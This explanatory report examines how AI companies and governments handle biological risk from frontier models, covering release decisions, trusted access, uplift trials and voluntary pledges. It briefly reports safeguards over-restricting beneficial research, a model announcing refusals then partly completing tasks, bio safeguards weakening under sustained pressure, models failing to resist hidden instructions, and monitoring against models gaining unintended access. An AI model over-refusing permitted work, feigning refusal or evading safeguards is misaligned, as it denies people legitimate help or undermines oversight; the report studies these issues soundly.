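OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on a release after advice from the Safety Advisory Group, a team of senior safety staff. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. It is independent of the managers who want to launch a product, but it is still part of the company.

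At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releases. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

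Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a great deal of power, because the same person approves releases, decides what the policy means, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. To guard against abuse, Anthropic lets staff report to another executive, sends complaints about the officer to at least one board member, and shows each Risk Report unredacted to at least 200 employees. Employees can therefore object to a release, but the policy gives them no power to stop it.

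Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal governance bodies, which review a written argument that the safeguards are adequate for the abilities found.

Outside reviewers have a limited role, particularly in biology. Anthropic's policy requires an external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model could cross CB-2 without requiring one. The trust can also request a review, and Anthropic can commission others voluntarily.

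The company also has a lot of say over when a model counts as "highly capable". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the independent evaluator METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for AI research. Five days later Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected and not on its current models. As Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out, Anthropic's report on its newest model, Mythos 5.2, put that model below the threshold, and both statements can be true. But the rule on external review refers to a model that crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether the new finding makes a review compulsory. The policy assigns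 such questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### Trusted access and monitoring

Anthropic's 2024 plan for its ASL-3 safeguards had four layers (Anthropic, 2026). Access controls set which protections apply to which users. Classifiers, separate AI models that scan requests and answers, block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Slower, more thorough systems review the conversations afterward. Staff fix any jailbreaks (tricks for getting past the safeguards) that are found.

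Companies can provide trusted access through a separate version of a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and Transparency Hub explain that the public can use Fable, which will not perform certain tasks in high-risk areas of biology, while Mythos is available for such work mainly through trusted access programmes. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic said it would judge applicants by their overall trustworthiness and by how beneficial their project was.

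OpenAI vets the developers in its Rosalind Biodefense programme, chooses the government teams and can withdraw access, so it decides who counts as a legitimate defender. In the bioresilience programme that Google DeepMind started in July 2026, the people who vet applicants likewise decide which researchers get the stronger tools.

If a company approves the wrong applicant, it removes a safeguard for somebody who may be dangerous. If it rejects a small vaccine laboratory because it doesn't recognise the name, the laboratory loses a useful tool, and Anthropic's policy gives it no right to appeal to an outside body. Companies can see how applicants use their models, but they may know less than a government about who the applicants are. They also have a reason to favour large institutions that could become paying customers, although there is no evidence that this has influenced a decision.

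Monitoring continues after release, and Anthropic mostly assesses its own work here too. In February 2026 it set a target of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological filters from April to September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The company chose the target, the comparison and the pass mark, but it had published the target and deadline beforehand, so it could not quietly replace them with easier ones.

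### What the written rules have achieved

The best argument for these frameworks is that companies acted before anyone had shown that a model could help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic did so with Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent. A regulator that had to prove danger first would probably have acted later, if at all. Nobody can know whether the same managers would have been as careful without a written rule. But cautious employees could cite the rule, and anyone at Anthropic who wanted weaker safeguards had to argue that the model was well below the threshold.

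Written rules also make it easier for critics to find specific faults. If the companies had judged each model privately, nobody could have shown that "High" was ambiguous, or that Anthropic had changed CB-2 shortly before a close decision. Anthropic has also published some of its own failures. In October 2024 it admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these failures had created minimal risk at most, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed work, which may well be true, but it was also extending a deadline that it had set for itself and missed.

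Discretion can make a company more cautious or less. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic's policy allows such a pause but requires one only in a few situations that depend on what its competitors are doing, so the decision relied largely on the judgement of the people in charge. Amodei also called for a law that would let regulators block a model's release, or even its training, if they found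 the risk unacceptable.

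## The expertise argument, tested on biological evaluations

Company staff choose the tests that feed a safety framework, read the results and decide what they mean. The usual defence of this arrangement is that nobody else knows enough to do it. The argument has four premises:

- A lab can examine a new model before anyone else does.
- It employs people who understand both the model and the biology.
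- It can keep hazardous details private.
- It can change a rule in weeks, while a legislature may take years.

Defenders conclude that labs should write the rules.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion covers three different jobs: supplying knowledge about what a model can do, writing the standard, including how much uplift is too much, and judging whether a company has met it. A drug company knows its drug better than any official does, and it pays for the trials, but a regulator decides what evidence is good enough and whether the company has produced it. A lab's knowledge gives it authority over all three jobs only if nobody else can acquire that knowledge safely and in time. Biology is a good test of this because people outside the labs produced much of the best public evidence.

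### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with practical biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus, using low-risk materials and with no teaching except in safety and the general use of AI. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

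The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did.

This result does not prove that the models were safe. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

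Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task with AI was 1.4 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced success by about a quarter, raised it to more than two and a half times, or had an effect anywhere in between. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. It is still evidence against a very large effect, at least for beginners using the models available that summer.

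Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but these results are not independent, since anyone who reached a late step had also passed the early ones. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so one such result could be due to chance.

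The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that made the work easier in some respects and harder in others. Participants had a laboratory, materials and separate, partly simplified tasks. But they could work only four hours a day and could not study at home, while a determined person might spend a year on it. The filters were also off, so the trial measured what the models could do, which may be more than a customer would get from them.

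The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, funded the trial together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Active Site, a research non-profit, designed and ran it with a senior author from METR. Staff at six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, helped with the design and operations. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but funders had no authority over the design.

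The researchers registered their main measure before the work began, fixed their analysis before they knew who was in which group, and published their code. These steps weaken the suspicion that the industry paid for a reassuring result. The low completion rate made a null result more likely, but it looks like an honest misjudgement, because outside forecasters made it too.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large wet-lab study that the Forum was funding with Sentinel Bio. This appears to be an advance notice of the same trial, since the funders, participants and two-group design match. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial using 2026 models.

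### The same generation of models on screen

Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computing task each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

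Access to AI raised novices' accuracy substantially, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval it gives (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts who had only the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

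The comparison with experts somewhat overstates the novices' performance. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novice results in the comparison come from the ten people who took the written tests. On one long virology task, AI gave no advantage, apparently because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. This suggests some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source quickly.

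Zhang and colleagues also drew a strong conclusion about safeguards, because 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. But participants who didn't mention difficulties may not have looked for any. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the safeguards fail, though it is a good reason to test them directly.

Participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences in model quality do not easily explain why AI helped a lot with computer-based tasks but little with laboratory work. The laboratory participants' chat transcripts offer a better explanation. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they frequently recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and beginners could not tell. AI users therefore ordered their supplies sooner than the other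 group but were no more likely to order the right ones. Participants who used the models more were also no more likely to succeed, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This matters for self-regulation because labs rely heavily on screen-based tests, which are quick. One of the trial's senior authors explains in an account of its lessons, published by METR (2026), that companies could once cite models' below-expert scores as a reason to rule out danger. Models now beat experts on most of these tests. In early 2025, o3 already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, and it scored 52.0% on the full virology test, higher than every expert who had taken it. Companies can't cite a score like that as a reason for confidence, but it also doesn't measure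 how many more people could complete the work.

SecureBio, a non-profit, has tried to measure what models can do as well as what they know. Its paper *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares models with biologists who have doctorates. The models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical work, but their results were more mixed on tasks that called for creativity. Anthropic's own red-teamers later reported a similar weakness in Opus 5.5. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND made a first assessment of AI agents working with specialised biological software, and recommended targeted tests of the agents' design abilities.

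| Test | Money or access | Who designed and ran it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and Packard Foundation | Active Site, with a METR co-author and advice from company staff | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the core tasks |
| Screen-based study by Zhang and colleagues | Acknowledgements name no outside funder | Scale AI and SecureBio, with university researchers | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
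| Virology Capabilities Test | Frontier Model Forum, through the AI Safety Fund | SecureBio | o3 beat 94% of virologists in 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 assessment by SecureBio | About a week's access from OpenAI, with filters off | SecureBio | 52.0% on the virology test, above every expert |

Scale AI sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025, so that study also had industry ties.

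These studies weaken the claim that only labs have the expertise. Non-profits designed and ran most of them, and relied on the companies for money, early versions of models and models without filters. The Forum deserves credit for some of this. The AI Safety Fund also supported about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats, and the Forum says that safety teams, regulators and academics can use the virology test. A shared test spares each developer the cost of building its own, and makes it harder for a developer to choose one that favours its own model. But the Forum's grants only help supply knowledge, and leave open what score should stop a release.

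### Do specialists know how much AI helps?

Before the trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group included 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median prediction of each group:

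| Who predicted | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the laboratory work best, made the forecasts furthest from the result. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this does not prove that virologists are bad forecasters. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Their figures also imply that AI would raise success by only a third, a smaller relative effect than other respondents predicted. They may have been closer to the truth about that effect than the superforecasters, who expected success to double with AI.

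A company or government that asks its biologists how much a model would help a novice is asking for the same kind of judgement. The survey therefore gives no reason to trust officials over lab staff, but it is a good reason to prefer measurement to expert opinion, including that of confidential red-teamers.

Some biologists think the danger is overstated. In 2024 dozens of scientists who design proteins with AI, including the future Nobel laureate David Baker, signed a statement saying that the benefits of current tools in their field far outweighed the potential for harm. They were writing about specialised software, much of which they had built, so they had a stake in the question as well as expertise. They also accepted some precautions, such as buying DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

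Sceptics also argue more generally that laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by hand from other people and a chatbot cannot pass it on. The low completion rate supports this. But over half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit skill. Tacit knowledge seems to be a serious barrier for some tasks and a weak one for others, and specialists did not reliably know which.

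After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the chance at 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it. In their view, a fivefold increase in novices' success would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much else. But in the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap that no lab has the expertise to close.

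Labs' specialists can be too cautious as well. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports interviews suggesting that model safeguards often restrict beneficial work. The researchers whose requests are refused are best placed to judge how much this hinders research, and most of them work outside the labs. The labs are acquiring more biologists. Anthropic, for instance, bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up that uses AI to discover drugs. The purchase brings in expertise, but it also gives Anthropic another reason to want its models to answer biological questions.

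### Keeping secrets and moving fast

The secrecy premise is sound in that a lab should not publish a model's most useful answers about dangerous agents, and too many outside testers would make a leak more likely. But other organisations also handle such material. The wet-lab trial had an advisory board of specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security, who assessed the risks of publishing its results. The Forum announced a similar review before releasing its bacterial test prompts. Governments hold classified information about weapons programmes that most company staff have never seen, so they are better informed than labs on some questions.

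Secrecy also makes it harder to defend letting a company judge its own compliance. If the public cannot see the evidence, someone outside the company must see it for the decision to be checked. The need for privacy limits how many people should see the evidence, but they need not all be employees.

The labs have a better case on speed. OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their biological safeguards before the trial's participants left the laboratory, sooner than any legislature could have acted. The trial's results suggest that the two companies acted before the danger was large, when precautions are most useful. The safeguards took months to build, so a developer that waited for a positive trial before starting would have been late.

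But a company can loosen a rule just as quickly, as Anthropic arguably did with CB-2. A legislature can also set the duty and let an agency revise the technical details, much as NIH revised its guidelines on recombinant DNA within a few years.

Good evidence is often slower than either. According to METR, companies typically plan to launch a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. A proper trial takes many weeks, and four new frontier models came out during this trial. Its results appeared about six months after the last session, when the companies had moved on to newer models, so even a rule-maker who acted quickly would have had to guess.

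The METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that companies run on every model. A company could then release a model on the basis of the quick tests and tighten its safeguards if the next trial went badly. He says this works only if the release can be reversed and the danger in the meantime is tolerable. It therefore doesn't work for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released.

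So the premises support requiring labs to share what they know, and probably giving them a large part in drafting technical details that need frequent revision. They do not support letting a lab decide whether it has complied. A company's early knowledge of its own model is useful to whoever judges compliance, but the company has the most to lose from an unfavourable judgement.

### Could government institutes do the work?

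Someone outside the labs must be able to use what the labs share. The two obvious candidates are Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States, but they are not equally prepared.

Staffing is a bigger obstacle to wet-lab trials than money. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another well-known biology benchmark. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is cheap once the participants are in place. But four staff worked on the trial full-time for over a year, and the author thinks a shortage of talent, especially in operations, is the main reason there are so few such trials. He suggests that AI safety institutes could run them, or that companies could fund them jointly.

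The British institute could afford this. It began in 2023 with £100 million, has reported a technical staff of over 100, and received another £120 million in October 2026, enough for dozens of trials of this size. It also has some experience, since Hong and colleagues cite its work among the few earlier studies of people doing hands-on laboratory tasks, which were mostly small or short. This public body has also supplied expertise to the people who test the industry's products, by building Inspect, the free testing software that Zhang and colleagues used to question the models and that SecureBio used for some of its tests of GPT-5.5.

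CAISI has far fewer resources. Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, so one trial would have taken about a fifth of the money. CAISI seems to have published little about biological testing of its own, although OpenAI names it as a partner. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says that SecureBio briefed CAISI staff working on biology-related standards. That is a sensible way for a small agency to learn, but it means CAISI draws on the same few specialists as the developers. The United States has also been closing biosecurity offices that could have helped.

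Both institutes still need companies to give them a model well before release, a version without filters, records of how people use it, and the results of internal tests. A company has these because it owns the model, not because of its expertise, and so far it decides whether to share them and for how long. Brief access limits what even a skilled tester can learn. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for about a week, in which three experienced scientists spent some 22 hours questioning it. They found that it sometimes announced a refusal and then completed part of the task, but they could not establish whether its safeguards would hold against a determined user.

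The largest gap in the evidence concerns experts. Every threshold for new weapons, such as Anthropic's CB-2, depends on how much a model adds to an already capable team, and the trial with 153 beginners cannot measure that. METR's author expects such studies to be much harder because skilled volunteers are scarce, success is hard to define in new research, and the results may themselves be dangerous. A government laboratory with security-cleared biologists is probably a better place for this work than a company's office, provided the companies lend it their unfiltered models.

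## Promises made to governments, and how many were kept

Since 2023, AI companies have repeatedly promised governments that they will test their models for biological dangers and report at least some of what they find. It is hard to establish how often they kept these promises, because the governments left most of the checking to others.

| Pledge | Who took part | Biological content | Who was to check | Penalty for a breach |
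|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies in 2023, and Apple in July 2024 | Red-teaming for biological, chemical and radiological risks | Nobody in particular | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies from four regions | Severe risks, with thresholds that each company sets | The companies, through public reporting | None |
| Review before release, under the US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that agree to it | Unclear; the known interventions concerned cyberattacks | The federal government | None for declining, but the government has other powers |
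| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) | Monitoring of models in areas "like" biosecurity and chemical threats | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, and a board committee | None |

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined the following summer. The first commitment covered red-teaming and explicitly included biology. Companies promised to pay significant attention to how a model could make it easier to develop, design, acquire or use a weapon.

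Two other commitments bear on biological risk. Companies promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights would escape the developer's filters and monitoring, as users of open-weight models do.

The original promise covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so it did not apply to a new model that was no more powerful than GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Companies said they intended to honour the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but the White House created no procedure for checking whether they did.

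Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge's wording and looked for evidence on all 16 companies up to 31 December 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, rather than press reports or leaks, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attribute much of it to vague wording in the pledge, which did not specify, for example, what a company must do to "protect children".

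The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off date. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red-teaming every area in the pledge, including biology. They were also the only two that demonstrably shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave CAISI's predecessor access to their models.

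Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17% for this commitment in their abstract, with 11 companies at zero, but their score table shows 23%, with 10 at zero. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has full marks in the table but is listed among the zeros in the text. The overall average of 53% matches the table, so 23% is probably the better figure.

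A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. A zero can also hide relevant work. Amazon scored zero on the coverage of red-teaming even though it had reported tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or for the effects of giving a model tools.

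Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking them, which raised the average for that commitment to 92%. Without this commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and other companies 41%, but members could earn up to two of the 30 points, or about seven percentage points, largely by belonging to the Forum. Those points explain at most a fifth of the gap, so members do seem to have disclosed more.

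The scores also cannot show what companies would have done without the pledge. Suppose a company satisfied 22 indicators at the end of 2024 but had already satisfied 18 before it signed (these numbers are invented). It would score 73%, although the pledge could have led to only four of those indicators. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the second group, and the researchers suspect this is because the early signatories' business practices fitted the pledge better. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* also found it unclear whether companies had made these efforts only because of the pledge.

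FedScoop contacted the 16 signatories in November 2024, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the White House, and only some explicitly promised to continue. Inflection said its commitments stood, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nobody formally cancelled the commitments, but the officials who had received them were leaving, and their successors had no particular reason to check on progress.

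### Seoul, where the promise had a deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Several had made no promise to the White House, including Samsung and Naver of South Korea, China's Zhipu AI, France's Mistral AI and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and when they would consider a risk intolerable. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

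The companies' Seoul promise let them decide which risks were severe and where to set the thresholds. Ministers at the same summit issued a more specific statement, in which they named help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons as a severe risk. Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul promise had a deadline, with the frameworks due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

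Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their safety frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, and Naver followed later in 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, as the Paris summit approached. In all, nine of the sixteen signatories published roughly on time. xAI produced only a draft, which applied to future models and not to those already in use. It promised a revised version within three months but took six.

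IBM, Inflection, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati research centre, do not seem to have published a comparable framework by the deadline. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) missed it by much more. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that both publish a full framework, more than two years after they promised one.

Five companies that had gone years without a framework published their first within about two weeks of each other, just as the deadline arrived. This timing is better evidence than the White House scores that a pledge can change behaviour. Some of the companies might have published one anyway, since the European Union was then drafting a code that would call for a similar document, but the deadline very probably explains why they published that month.

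Publishing a framework is a single task, however, while a company has to apply it to every new model. In 2025 three companies faced complaints about this:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in late March and published a short safety report about three weeks later. It had described the release as experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied.
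- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July without a report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. A report appeared in August.

The Seoul text does not settle any of these disputes. Companies promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, but they set no deadline for reporting on each model and did not agree on a test for what counts as a frontier model or a release. Nobody was responsible for ruling on the complaints. Google's critics read the text more sensibly, since a person looking for help with a pathogen can use an experimental model just as well as a finished one. For about three weeks, the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro without any published account of how it had done on biological tests.

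### What the newer scorecards measure

The *AI Safety Index* is broader than the study of the White House pledge. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, from public documents and a survey that five of them completed. It grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside reviewers graded each company in each area. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and did not publish the individual ones.

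| Company | Signed at Seoul | White House score, 2024 | Index grade overall, 2026 | Index grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | 77% (Google) | C | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | Not a signatory | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not a signatory | D- | F |
| xAI | Yes | Not a signatory | F | D- |
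| DeepSeek | No | Not a signatory | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not a signatory | F | F |

Risk assessment is the most relevant area for biology because it includes uplift trials and tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead on both scorecards, and Meta trails them. The scorecards give different levels mainly because they use different standards. Wang and colleagues gave points for any step that met a minimum reading of the pledge, while the index reviewers judged companies against what they thought safety required, so a company could keep all its promises and still get a C from the reviewers.

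Outsiders can infer little about the lower-scoring companies from whether they signed at Seoul. Alibaba Cloud never signed, but it scored slightly higher than two signatories, xAI and Mistral. The reviewers also complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause if a model became too dangerous. This puts the last-resort promise made at Seoul in doubt.

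The institute behind the grades is a campaigning body, and several of its reviewers share its concern about catastrophic risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add safety controls suited to their own needs. This objection has some force for ordinary business uses, but not for biology, because an attacker who downloads a model will not add safety controls. It also does not excuse Mistral's failure to publish a framework it had promised.

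Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched a different kind of scorecard in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, it uses 17 benchmarks to test how models behave, regardless of what their developers have promised. It found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A study of company documents would probably miss this, because a company can truthfully report that it has safeguards without showing how long they hold. Gray Swan built some of its tests with Nvidia but says it funds the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's open model did worst at resisting instructions hidden in the material it reads, so the partnership does not seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favor.

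### The June 2026 order

The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary regime under which the government scrutinises frontier models before their public release, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Companies did not sign anything in the way they had in 2023. The law firm thinks the president was reacting to cybersecurity risks, and it does not mention biology in connection with the order.

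The government soon intervened in two releases. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in June, using an export-control directive that cited national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) links the restrictions on Anthropic's models to worries about cyber capabilities. OpenAI then limited an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess it, and released the model to the public on 9 July. It is unclear whether officials used the procedure from the June order in either case.

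These cases show that companies can be under pressure to accept a "voluntary" review. A company may decline, but it knows that the government has already used export controls against a model that worried officials. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further in *The strongest AI bills yet*, arguing that a bill requiring official approval for every advanced model would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

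If they are right, this is the only one of the four arrangements in which somebody outside the company can hold up a release. But outsiders cannot easily predict what officials will do. The 2023 commitments at least named biological risks, whereas a developer cannot tell from these two cases whether the government would treat a worrying result in virology as seriously as one in hacking. The review also provides no public standard for judging the company's conduct or the government's.

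### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Several people at the meeting did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges.

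The accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and after release, and makes sure they do not hack into systems or gain unintended access. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that problems are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then checks the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both the internal team and the outside reviewer.

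The accord mentions biology once, in its first layer. In the extracts published by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They do not commit to any threshold, test or safeguard specific to biology. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards.

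A company that does none of this faces no penalty. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that the document has no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". The strength of the promise is also debatable, because the document states that companies "should" put the four layers in place, but its closing sentence commits each signatory to doing so.

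How much the accord adds depends on the company. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* argues that it goes little further than existing promises, because Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. That is fair for those two companies, but the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and had told Meta to establish a way of auditing its safety framework. The accord will have added something if xAI forms a working safety team and Meta hires a serious auditor.

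The agreement to meet may also matter because companies that coordinate on safety risk breaking competition law. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already face a lawsuit alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord could give companies some protection. But a White House document is not a legal exemption, so cautious lawyers may still advise them to say little at these meetings.

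On 3 December the administration met the signatories and announced dates:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

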